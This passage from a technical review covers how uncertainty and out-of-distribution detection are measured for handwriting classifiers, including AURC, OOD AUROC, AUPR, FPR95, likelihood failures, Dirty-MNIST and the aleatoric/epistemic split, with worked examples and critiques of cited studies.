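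Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy. On a large test set, a random order has an excess AURC of 0.25 if the classifier is 70% accurate and 0.01 if it is 99% accurate, though the order is equally useless in both cases. The difference between AUGRC and its oracle value also shrinks with accuracy, but by a known factor, acc(1 − acc). Dividing by this factor gives 1 minus the failure AUROC, which separates the quality of the order from the classifier's accuracy.

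González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, report a monotonicity ratio alongside the area. They divide the accuracy-rejection curve into bins and calculate the share of bins in which accuracy doesn't fall. For the ten invented predictions, accuracy rises or stays level in five of the curve's nine steps, so the ratio is 56%. A perfect order would get 100%.

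The ratio reflects dips that an area can miss, but it depends on the bins much as ECE does. Removing one correct prediction always lowers accuracy if any errors remain, so with one prediction per step, even a good uncertainty score would produce long runs of tiny falls when the classifier makes few errors.

González-García and colleagues used the ratio to compare measures of uncertainty for credal sets on 64 datasets from KEEL, a public repository. On the 59 datasets with at most ten classes, their own measure of epistemic uncertainty had an average area of 86.8 and a ratio of 64.6%, while an entropy-based measure had an average area of 79.5 and a ratio of 46.7%. The ratio and the area never ranked two measures in opposite orders in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether the ratio adds much beyond describing the curve's shape.

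None of these summaries shows whether a difference between two methods is due to more than chance. Sale and colleagues compared variance-based and entropy-based uncertainty from ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They averaged their curves over five runs and shaded one standard deviation around each, and the corresponding curves nearly coincided. The shading shows how much results vary between training runs, but every run uses the same test images, so one method could still do better each time because a few of those images happen to suit it.

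Traub and colleagues dealt with this by drawing 500 new test sets at random from the original, with replacement, and ranking the methods on each. They then tested every pair of methods for a significant difference and corrected for the number of tests. The rankings were stable for both AURC and AUGRC, which suggests that the differences between the two rankings come from the measures and not from the sample. In a few cases a method had a worse average rank than its neighbour but beat it significantly in a direct comparison. They therefore advise against choosing a method by its rank alone.

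The experiments on digits fall short of this standard. Caprio and colleagues give one area per method and severity, without a range. The results on mixed digits and letters, on EDL and on digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees are plotted as curves, without significance tests. Chance is a particular problem for AURC on clean MNIST. With 10,000 test digits and 82 errors, ranking one error as the most certain prediction would add about 0.001 to the AURC, almost 30 times the AURC of a perfect ranking.

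## The view that uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that reads American ZIP codes only has to recognize the digits 0 to 9. If it gets an envelope addressed to Canada, where postcodes mix letters and digits, it will read a K as some digit, and any digit is wrong. Accuracy is therefore no use as a test on such inputs, and neither is calibration. Since every answer is wrong, a calibrated network would need zero confidence, but the largest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 0.1. We can reasonably ask only that the network report high uncertainty, so that a person checks the envelope.

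A network can be perfectly calibrated on digits, give every wrong digit prediction lower confidence than every correct one, and still classify a letter K as a 4 with 99% confidence. Training it on examples of unfamiliar images has limited benefit. Valdenegro-Toro points out that the set of unknown classes has no bound, and that a detector trained on some unfamiliar datasets will probably do well on those and fail on others. People who hold this view therefore want uncertainty to rise on anything unlike the training data, including inputs nobody anticipated.

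### How testers score detection

A detector gives each image an uncertainty score *u* and flags the image as unfamiliar if the score reaches a threshold. A low threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more familiar ones. The ROC curve plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images flagged by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it, the OOD AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar image has lower uncertainty than a random unfamiliar one:

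$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{ood}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{fam}}\,N_{\text{unf}}}\sum_{i\ \text{familiar}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{unfamiliar}}\mathbf{1}[u_i < u_j]$$

The formula is the same as for failure AUROC, except that it compares familiar with unfamiliar images instead of right with wrong answers.

The invented table of ten predictions contains no letters, but we can treat its rotated digits as the unfamiliar group, as many papers do. If we pair each clean digit with each rotated one, the clean digit has the higher confidence in 23 of the 25 pairs. Both exceptions involve prediction 6, a rotated digit with a confidence of 0.96. The OOD AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, while the failure AUROC of the same ten confidences is only 0.76.

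A detector that rejects all five rotated digits has a perfect OOD AUROC, but it discards two correct predictions, 7 and 9. A score that assigns 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one would be ideal for deciding which predictions to accept. Yet its OOD AUROC is only 0.80, lower than the actual classifier's, because it doesn't separate the two correctly read rotated digits from the clean ones. OOD AUROC is therefore much better suited to letters and clothing, where no prediction can be correct, than to rotated digits.

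Two other common measures are precision, the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, and recall, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall. If we flag the ten invented predictions from the least confident upwards, the first four are rotated, so precision is 1. To reach the fifth rotated digit, prediction 6, we must also flag two clean digits, which lowers precision to 5/7. The average precision over the five rotated digits is 0.94.

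The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) fixes the threshold so that the detector finds 95% of the group it is looking for, and gives the share of the other group that it picks up by mistake. With five images per group, 95% means all five. Papers differ in which group they treat as the one to find, and only AUROC is unaffected by the choice:

| Measure | Finding the rotated digits | Finding the clean digits |
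|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUPR | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| FPR95 | 40% | 20% |

AUPR also depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. If the table held ten copies of each clean digit, the AUROC would stay at 0.92 but the AUPR for finding rotated digits would fall to 0.84. This makes AUPR harder to compare between papers, but it reflects a real problem, which is that most flagged images can be false alarms when unfamiliar ones are rare. If 100 of a day's 10,000 characters are letters, and a detector catches 95 of them while flagging 10% of the digits, a clerk would have to check 1,085 images, of which only 9% would be letters.

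Separate histograms of predictive entropy for familiar and unfamiliar images show where the two groups overlap, which single-number metrics do not show. If 3% of clothing images get lower entropy than every digit and the other 97% get higher entropy than every digit, the AUROC is 0.97. The FPR95 for detecting clothing is zero, the best possible score, because it leaves out the 5% of clothing images that are hardest to detect. The histogram would show the missed images as a small peak at the far left, and any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag every digit.

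### Confidence as a detector

The simplest detector flags any image for which the network's confidence in its prediction is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later methods. It needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar images, but Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues judge its performance unsatisfactory in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019). Hendrycks and Gimpel's network assigned higher confidence, on average, to noise than to the digits it misread. Most of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested gave highly confident predictions on notMNIST letters.

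Part of the trouble is in the softmax function, which uses only the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 7 give the same confidence as logits of 3 and 0, about 0.95. An unfamiliar image may produce weak logits for every class, and softmax discards this information. The energy score keeps it:

$$E = -T\,\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k/T)$$

With the temperature *T* set to 1, the energy is −10.05 for the first pair of logits and −3.05 for the second. If familiar images have larger logits, they have lower energy. Valdenegro-Toro says that familiar images usually have higher energy, which doesn't fit this formula. Users would benefit from checking the direction on images of known origin, because reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

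Large logits don't guarantee that an input is familiar either. Abdelzad and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores are better at finding confusing digits than images far from all the training data, because confidence is low mainly near the boundaries between classes. They cite a 2018 result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that high confidence far from the training data is unavoidable in softmax networks. Many networks are built from linear pieces, so the lead of one logit over another typically grows in proportion to distance once an input is far enough out in a given direction. If a lead of 3 grows to 12, confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.99999. Pixel values have an upper limit, which limits how far an image can be from MNIST, but nothing built into the network makes confidence fall as that distance increases.

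Abdelzad and colleagues blame the last layers, because training optimizes them to separate the classes from one another, not to separate digits from everything else. Their detector averages the activity in each channel of an earlier layer, fits a boundary around the averages for the training images, and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. Choosing the layer requires one unfamiliar dataset, but for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, four different datasets led to the same early layer.

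### When digits seem more likely than clothes

Another approach uses a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the probability distribution of the training images, and a detector can use −ln *p*(*x*) as the uncertainty of image *x*. Valdenegro-Toro calls this the best possible method in theory, since images unlike the training data should have a density near zero.

This expectation can fail completely in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that generative models can give unfamiliar datasets a higher likelihood than their training data (cited by Abdelzad and colleagues). In the best-known example with small grey images, models trained on Fashion-MNIST give MNIST digits a higher likelihood than the images of clothes they were trained on. A detector based on this likelihood would rank most digits as more familiar than most clothes, so its AUROC would be below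 the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The log-likelihood of an image is a sum over its 784 pixels. Suppose a model trained on clothes gives each black background pixel a probability of 0.95, each garment pixel 0.1, and each pen-stroke pixel 0.01. A coat with 400 garment pixels has a log-likelihood of about −941. A digit with 150 stroke pixels has about −723, so it is far more likely under the model. Each stroke pixel is a tenth as probable as a garment pixel, but the digit has fewer stroke pixels than the coat has garment pixels, and the rest of the image is highly probable black background.

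The same arithmetic suggests that the failure will not appear when a model is trained on MNIST digits and tested on Fashion-MNIST clothes. The clothes have both less probable pixels and more of them, so likelihood should separate the two sets easily. A paper that reports only this test can therefore miss a serious weakness that swapping the datasets would expose.

Ren and colleagues (2019), whose diagnosis Valdenegro-Toro explains, also blame the background. They train a second model to capture background statistics and subtract its log-likelihood from the first model's. If the second model in our example gives black pixels 0.95 and all other pixels 0.03, the black pixels' contributions cancel. The coat scores +482 and the digit −165, which correctly ranks the coat above the digit. The drawback is having to work out what counts as background and train another model on it.

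A better density model might not solve the problem on its own, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, an image can lie where the density is highest and still be unlike any typical sample. For example, a 784-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at the centre, but practically all samples lie far from the centre, at nearly the same distance.

### Digits against clothes

Images of clothing are usually an easy out-of-distribution test for a digit classifier. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with MC dropout on MNIST and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, and predictive entropy separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.97. The entropy histograms overlap only a little, but some clothing images got very low entropy and some digits got high entropy. Ensembles gave very similar results.

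The uncertain digits were malformed or written in unusual ways, so high entropy was a sensible response, even though it lowers the AUROC. Low entropy on some of the clothes was a failure, and a sorting machine would accept those images. Readers can't tell from an AUROC of 0.97 how much of the 0.03 shortfall comes from each.

In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) add an eleventh "garbage" class to a digit classifier for unfamiliar images and fill it with random noise. After each round of training, they generate images that the network assigns to each class. At first these look like noise, so they are added to the garbage class before training continues. Over successive rounds, the generated images look more like real training data.

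The network trained on MNIST classified 98.1% of digits correctly and put 89.5% of Fashion-MNIST images into the garbage class. The network trained on Fashion-MNIST rejected 90.2% of digits. These figures can't be compared directly with Valdenegro-Toro's AUROC of 0.97, which summarizes a whole ROC curve, because each rejection rate describes a single operating point. The MNIST network rejected at most 1.9% of digits, so if we treat its garbage decision as one point on the ROC curve, its AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.88 to nearly 1.

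Suhail and colleagues also report that the least confident familiar image had higher confidence than the most confident unfamiliar image not assigned to the garbage class. If this holds for every image, one extra threshold would catch all the unfamiliar images that the garbage class missed. They leave that threshold to future work, and the claim is hard to reconcile with other results. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025), a different MNIST network gave one 6 from its own training set an output of 0.495 for 6 and 0.491 for 5. For the claim to hold, every coat and shoe that the garbage class missed would need to have lower confidence than digits like this one.

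The garbage class caught 82.2% of the SVHN house numbers and 80.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, lower shares than for the datasets that look more like MNIST. Researchers often divide unfamiliar datasets into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which should be easy to detect. Valdenegro-Toro's list puts notMNIST among the near sets for MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST among the far ones. Suhail and colleagues' results don't follow that order, so how different a dataset looks to a person is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to detect.

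### Letters with the shape of digits

EMNIST letters are an imperfect unfamiliar set for a digit classifier. They are handwritten and have the right format, but an O can look just like a 0 and an I just like a 1, so high confidence on such letters is not a fault.

A detector that relies on shape therefore cannot get a perfect score. Each of the 26 letters has the same number of images in the Letters test set. Suppose the O's and I's get the same spread of uncertainty as ordinary digits, while every other letter gets higher uncertainty than every digit. An O or I then has a 50% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen digit, so the AUROC is 24/26 + ½ × 2/26, or 0.96. If Z is also confused with 2 and S with 5 in the same way, the limit falls to 0.92. The real limit depends on how people write these letters, and nobody can compute it exactly. But an AUROC of 0.99 on this test is suspicious,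 because the detector may be responding to something other than shape.

Sikar and colleagues found that a letter can produce almost the same output as a typical digit. For each digit, their detector averages the softmax outputs of correctly classified training images to get a central point. It rejects a new image if its output is at least a threshold distance from the central point of the predicted class. They tested an MNIST network on images from English Handwritten Characters, converted to MNIST's format. The output for one lowercase z was only 0.009 from the central point for 2, so most thresholds would accept it. The average distance for lowercase z was 0.21, so the detector can accept some images of a letter and reject others.

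Testers can drop the letters that look like digits, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that some pairs of datasets require this kind of removal. If testers look at the scores first and then remove the letters to which the network gave high confidence, they delete the detector's failures, which improves the result without improving the detector. It is safer to fix the list in advance, or to ask people who don't know the source of an image whether it could be a digit. Dropping whole classes also removes some useful images, such as an I with long serifs that nobody would take for a 1.

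### Characters that fill the frame differently

Even after the lookalikes are removed, a detector may get a high AUROC only because EMNIST's characters are larger in the frame than MNIST's. Detectors that use an early layer may be especially prone to this, since early layers tend to respond to edges and stroke width more than to whole shapes.

EMNIST's digits are the natural control. Both datasets come from NIST's handwriting forms, so some EMNIST digits may be MNIST digits framed differently. Comparing the two versions would isolate the effect of framing almost perfectly.

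Sikar and colleagues ran a control of this kind, though with a different source. They put both the digits and the letters from English Handwritten Characters through the same network. The table gives the share of images rejected at three thresholds. A threshold of 0.05 is roughly equivalent to requiring at least 95% confidence.

| Distance threshold | MNIST digits | Digits from the other source | Letters from the other source | CIFAR-10 photographs |
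|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 61.3% | 97.0% |

At the strictest threshold, the detector rejects 61.3% of letters and 8.2% of MNIST digits, a gap of 53 points. But it also rejects 32.2% of the digits from the other source, so nearly half of the gap (24 points) is due to the new source rather than to letters. This estimate is rough because there are only 550 digits from the other source, and because the network trained on these MNIST images and should find them especially easy.

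The AUROC shows the same effect. Joining the points for the study's nine thresholds with straight lines gives the letters an AUROC of about 0.77 against MNIST digits but only about 0.66 against digits from their own source. Both are probably underestimates, since a real ROC curve usually lies above such lines. The lower number is the better measure of whether the network notices letters. Almost four letters in ten would still pass the strictest threshold.

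Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, ran a detection test with EMNIST letters. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST to more than 99% accuracy and picked 1,000 training digits as reference examples. For each test image, their method, SimplEx, takes the 50 values in the network's last hidden layer and finds the closest weighted average of the reference digits' values in that layer. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The remaining distance is the residual, and a large residual means that no mixture of the reference digits accounts for the image.

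Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 MNIST digits with 100 EMNIST letters, sorted the images by residual and counted the letters as they went down the list. A perfect detector would find all 100 letters in the first 100 images. SimplEx did about as well as two simpler methods that average the seven nearest reference digits. They conclude that the network's internal representation reflects the difference between the two datasets.

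The careful wording of that conclusion is justified, because a difference between datasets may not be a difference between letters and digits. They didn't set the lookalikes aside or test EMNIST's digits, so the residual may reflect differences in how the images are framed. SimplEx could also miss a letter whose representation lies halfway between the 2s and the 7s, because the residual would be zero even though the letter isn't close to any digit. The nearest-neighbour methods would be more likely to detect such letters, but they did no better than SimplEx, so these letters were probably rare among the 100.

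Two other designs avoid the framing problem. A tester can train the network on EMNIST's digits instead of MNIST's, so that the digits and letters go through the same conversion. Or, as Valdenegro-Toro suggests for any single dataset, the tester can leave one class out of training and use it as the unfamiliar set. A network that has never trained on a 7 should be unsure about 7s, which have the same framing, pens and writers as the other digits. The result will depend on the digit, because a 9 looks much more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the tester should leave out each digit in turn.

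### One letter among four digits

In the tests so far, the whole image is unfamiliar. The mosaic experiment from *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, described earlier, replaces only one of four digits with an EMNIST letter. Ten networks predict the number formed by the four tiles, from thousands at the top left to units at the bottom right. The table gives the OOD AUROC for three measures of uncertainty, all based on the logarithmic score. It also includes two tests in which all four tiles come from other sources.

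| What changes | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands digit becomes a letter | 0.855 | 0.709 | 0.922 |
| Hundreds digit becomes a letter | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Tens digit becomes a letter | 0.560 | 0.534 | 0.595 |
| Units digit becomes a letter | 0.551 | 0.528 | 0.581 |
| All four tiles from Fashion-MNIST | 0.950 | 0.804 | 0.974 |
| All four tiles from SVHN | 0.986 | 0.919 | 0.980 |

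A letter in the thousands place is easy to detect, and the same kind of letter anywhere else is hardly better than a coin toss. The letters haven't changed, only their effect on the answer. The epistemic measure compares the mean μ and variance σ² that each of the *M* networks predicts for the number:

$$\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\frac{\sigma_j^2+(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_i^2}-1\right]$$

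Suppose every network predicts a standard deviation of 500, and one network reads the letter as a 3 while another reads it as an 8. If the letter is in the thousands place, their predictions differ by 5,000, and the term (μᵢ − μⱼ)²/σᵢ² is 100. In the hundreds place the term is 1. In the units place it is only 0.0001, so the difference between the predictions is negligible compared with the predicted noise.

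Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the number is for. In an amount of money, a misread last digit makes little difference, so low uncertainty is reasonable. In a postcode, every digit matters equally, and a system that overlooks a letter in three places out of four is useless as a detector. A classifier that read each tile separately would not have this problem. The experiment tests how much an unfamiliar part affects the output, not whether the system can detect it.

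The columns give some support to the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the right measure for unfamiliar inputs. It does better than the aleatoric measure in every row and better than the total in every row but the last. However, the SVHN tiles show digits, yet the system separates them from MNIST at least as well as it separates clothing. Colour photographs turned into small tiles differ from pen strokes in so many ways that the score need not reflect what they depict.

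### When letters are the familiar set

If a network trains on EMNIST letters, some of the familiar inputs are themselves ambiguous. Nouri (2025), in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition*, converted each letter into two maps of its horizontal and vertical edges and trained a fully connected network on them. The network classified 92.50% of 20,720 test letters correctly, which leaves about 1,554 errors. It classified 187 I's as L and 221 L's as I, and these make up more than a quarter of all errors. It also classified 125 G's as Q and 51 Q's as G.

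The convolutional network in Nouri's 2026 paper, described earlier, made far fewer errors on a test set of almost the same size. The comparison shows where the improvement came from:

| Errors | Edge-map network (2025) | Convolutional network (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and L | 408 | 344 | −16% |
| G and Q | 176 | 137 | −22% |
| All others | about 970 | 427 | −56% |

The better network removed more than half of the ordinary errors but only a sixth of the confusions between I and L. If those confusions were mainly due to the weaker network's limitations, they would probably have fallen about as much as the ordinary errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2025 study drew its test letters from a copy of the Letters split with 103,600 images instead of 145,600. Still, a gap this wide is good evidence that many I's and L's can't be told apart from the image alone.

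For such an image, the network should divide the probability evenly between I and L, which gives a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. A detector based on either number will tend to flag this familiar letter as unfamiliar. If half of the I's and L's had higher uncertainty than every unfamiliar image, the AUROC could not exceed 0.96, even if the detector made no other mistake. A tester might conclude that the network fails to detect unfamiliar inputs, when the score is lower because the network is correctly uncertain about ambiguous letters. The conflict is much larger on Dirty-MNIST, which deliberately includes ambiguous digits among the familiar images.

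An AUROC can also hide a problem confined to a few classes. Nouri measured how well the 2025 network's score for each letter separated that letter from the other 25. The letter I had the lowest AUROC, 0.9917, which looks almost perfect even though the network confused I and L hundreds of times. The AUROC is high because most of the pairs it counts compare an I with a letter that is easy to tell apart from it, such as M or S. Similarly, a digit classifier could accept every handwritten K as a 4 and still have an OOD AUROC of about 0.96 on the full set of letters, so a tester should report the AUROC for each letter separately.

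## The view that ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs must be told apart

Suppose a post office's network is unsure about two images, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 and a letter K from a Canadian address. A second reader who sees only the digit can't know which one the writer meant and needs the whole envelope, where the name of the town may rule out one of the two postcodes. A clerk can read the K at a glance, and the network could learn to do so if its developers added letters to the training data. A single uncertainty score can give both images the same value, so the post office can't tell from the score which remedy to use.

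de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, make the same argument about photographs. If an object is clearly visible but the model doesn't know it, a person or a better model may be able to name it. If something hides the object, asking a person is pointless and the user should take a new picture. People who hold this view therefore want two numbers, one for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty, and they want each to respond only to its own cause.

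### How total entropy splits in two

The usual way to get two numbers needs several predictions for the same image, from an ensemble, MC dropout or SVI. If *p*ₘ is the set of class probabilities from prediction *m*, and *H* is entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

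The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the members' separate predictions, and the mutual information is the total minus this average. It measures how much we would learn about the predicted label if we knew which member had made the prediction. If all the members give the same probabilities, we would learn nothing, so the mutual information is zero.

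The table shows two invented images, each with predictions from two ensemble members that choose between 4 and 9.

| Image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Both images have the same total entropy, so only the split distinguishes them. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dayton, Schizas and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split but with logarithms to base 2, which would change both totals in the table from 0.693 to 1. Entropy values from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same base.

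A single network can rank an unfamiliar image as far more certain than an ambiguous one. Either member alone would do so here, giving the unfamiliar image an entropy of only 0.056. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. If two images have about the same total entropy and one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one member must give the image with higher mutual information the lower entropy. Someone who trains only one network can't know in advance whether it will rank the images this way.

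Mutual information can't exceed ln *M* for an ensemble of *M* members, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five. The total entropy, which is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, can't exceed ln *K* for *K* classes. If every member spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, the expected entropy equals the total and the mutual information is zero. An image that is both illegible and unfamiliar therefore can't score high on both expected entropy and mutual information. According to de Jong and colleagues, this objection to the split comes from a 2023 paper by Wimmer and colleagues.

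### Dirty-MNIST

MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can still do well on it. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to expose this weakness. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They compressed images of two different digits, mixed the lists and decoded the mixture into an image somewhere between the two digits.

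An ensemble of existing MNIST classifiers then estimated the probability of each label, and the researchers drew several labels per image from these probabilities. The same image can therefore appear in the data labelled once as a 4 and once as a 9. They used the ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images, and selected from the rest so that each class kept a wide range of ambiguity.

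The result, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST is equal parts Ambiguous-MNIST and ordinary MNIST, totaling 120,000 training and 20,000 test images. Fashion-MNIST is the unfamiliar set and is used only for testing.

*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* sets out the three usual measurements:

- accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits
- the AUROC of expected entropy for separating ordinary digits from ambiguous ones
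- the OOD AUROC of mutual information for separating both kinds of digit from clothing

The comparison with clothing is the hardest to pass with a mixed score because half of the familiar images are ambiguous and should still get low epistemic uncertainty. The paper also plots mutual information against expected entropy for every test image. Ordinary digits should be low on both, ambiguous digits high only on expected entropy, and clothing high only on mutual information.

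Researchers disagree on this target. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, want epistemic uncertainty to rise in steps from ordinary digits to ambiguous digits to clothing. A method that fully met their standard would put the ambiguous digits in the wrong place on the other paper's plot.

### Two scores from one network

Mukhoti and colleagues' own method, DDU, uses two separate scores instead of splitting an entropy. The aleatoric score is the softmax entropy of a single trained network. The epistemic score comes from DDU's Gaussian model of each class and measures how densely the training images surround a new image in the feature space of the network's last convolutional layer. The table shows how well each score separated Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST in three networks.

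| Network | ECE on Dirty-MNIST | OOD AUROC, softmax entropy | OOD AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.22% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.11% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 2.34% | 83.0% | 99.9% |

The softmax column supports the case for two scores. Valdenegro-Toro used predictive entropy to separate ordinary MNIST digits from the same clothing images and got an AUROC of 0.97. If the networks here did equally well on the ordinary half of Dirty-MNIST, their overall AUROC of 0.84 would mean only about 0.71 on the ambiguous half. The comparison is rough because Valdenegro-Toro used MC dropout and a different network.

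Density can identify unfamiliar images only if the network keeps their internal representations apart from those of familiar images. LeNet and VGG-16 mapped some images of clothes to the same region as digits, a failure called feature collapse. ResNet-18 has residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output and so preserve differences between images. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch those differences. On photographs, residual connections seemed to matter more than spectral normalisation.

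Mukhoti and colleagues use ECE to judge the aleatoric score. This is weak evidence, because a network can have a low ECE without separating ambiguous digits from clear ones.

Their active-learning experiment is closer to a real decision. A program started with 20 labelled digits, then repeatedly selected five more for labelling and retrained, until it had 300. When the pool contained only ordinary MNIST digits, DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and a single network using softmax entropy needed 245. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 using mutual information and 185 using total entropy.

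They then filled the pool with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50%. The ensemble's total entropy also did worse than DDU, and the gap widened as the training set grew. Choosing high-entropy digits from such a pool uses up labels on ambiguous digits, whose labels are partly random. This is the best evidence on handwriting that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty hurts performance, though few real collections have 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one.

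### Evidential and low-precision networks

Yoon and Kim tested eight methods on Dirty-MNIST. Their own, F-EDL, replaces the Dirichlet distribution in EDL with a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, and the mixture can have several peaks. The table gives AUPR instead of AUROC. "Errors" is the AUPR for separating correct from wrong answers using aleatoric uncertainty, and "Clothing" is the AUPR for separating digits from Fashion-MNIST using epistemic uncertainty.

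| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Errors | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | largest softmax output | 83.9% | 96.0% | 98.1% |
| MC dropout | averages predictions with random units off | 84.1% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| DDU | softmax entropy and density | 84.1% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| EDL | Dirichlet distribution | 77.4% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| I-EDL | EDL weighted by Fisher information | 83.5% | 95.6% | 94.1% |
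| R-EDL | EDL with an adjustable prior | 83.4% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| DAEDL | EDL with density | 84.1% | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| F-EDL | mixture of Dirichlet distributions | 84.3% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Seven of the eight accuracies lie within a percentage point of each other, probably because the random labels limit how accurate any classifier can be. If an image has a 60% chance of being labelled 4 and a 40% chance of being labelled 9, even a perfect classifier is right only 60% of the time.

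The AUPR figures are less impressive than they look, because random ordering also scores high. When correct answers are the positive class, a random order gets an AUPR equal to the accuracy, about 84%, so DDU's 82.7% for detecting errors is no better than chance. DDU's aleatoric score is an ordinary softmax entropy, which should do about as well as confidence, so Yoon and Kim may have used the density score here by mistake. For detecting clothing images, a random order would get about 67% with the test-set sizes that Mukhoti and colleagues give.

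Even so, plain confidence scored 98.1% on clothing, higher than MC dropout and three of the evidential methods. This counts against the claim that one score isn't enough when digits are ambiguous, and it is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 83–84% for softmax entropy in the earlier experiment. The two papers use different networks and different measures, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

Yoon and Kim illustrate F-EDL with an ambiguous 9 that resembles a 7. EDL gives a distribution with one overconfident peak, while F-EDL gives separate peaks near 7 and near 9, which they present as a better picture of the ambiguity. But two separate peaks are equivalent to two confident ensemble members that disagree, and the entropy split counts that disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Yoon and Kim's own variance formula also treats this spread in the class probabilities as epistemic. A purely ambiguous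 digit should have one narrow peak at 50–50. They acknowledge that F-EDL doesn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* tests how much numerical precision is needed to tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Small devices store each value with few bits, and a 4-bit value can take only 16 levels. The experiments used SVI networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and made 100 predictions per image. The joint version uses low precision for both the learned distributions and the weights drawn from them.

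| Precision | Accuracy on MNIST | AUROC, ordinary vs ambiguous | AUROC, digits vs clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.6% | 97.0% | 84.7% |
| 4 bits, joint | 97.3% | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 bits, joint | 96.8% | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| 3 bits, distributions only | 96.5% | 94.1% | 93.1% |

With joint 3-bit precision, accuracy falls by less than one point and the AUROC for clothing by ten, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the damage. The last row has the best AUROC for clothing in the table, yet the paper reports that the two kinds of uncertainty separate less well at 3 bits in this version too. The AUROC for clothing ignores expected entropy, so readers need the scatter plot to see whether clothes also look ambiguous.

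The split also depended on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. At 7 bits, networks with SoftPlus, a smooth alternative to the common ReLU function, separated clothing from ambiguous digits, but networks with ReLU did not. The paper suggests that its results will help designers of analog hardware, which naturally computes at low precision, but the experiments ran in software, and the paper leaves tests on analog prototypes to future work.

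### Telling the network how noisy its input is

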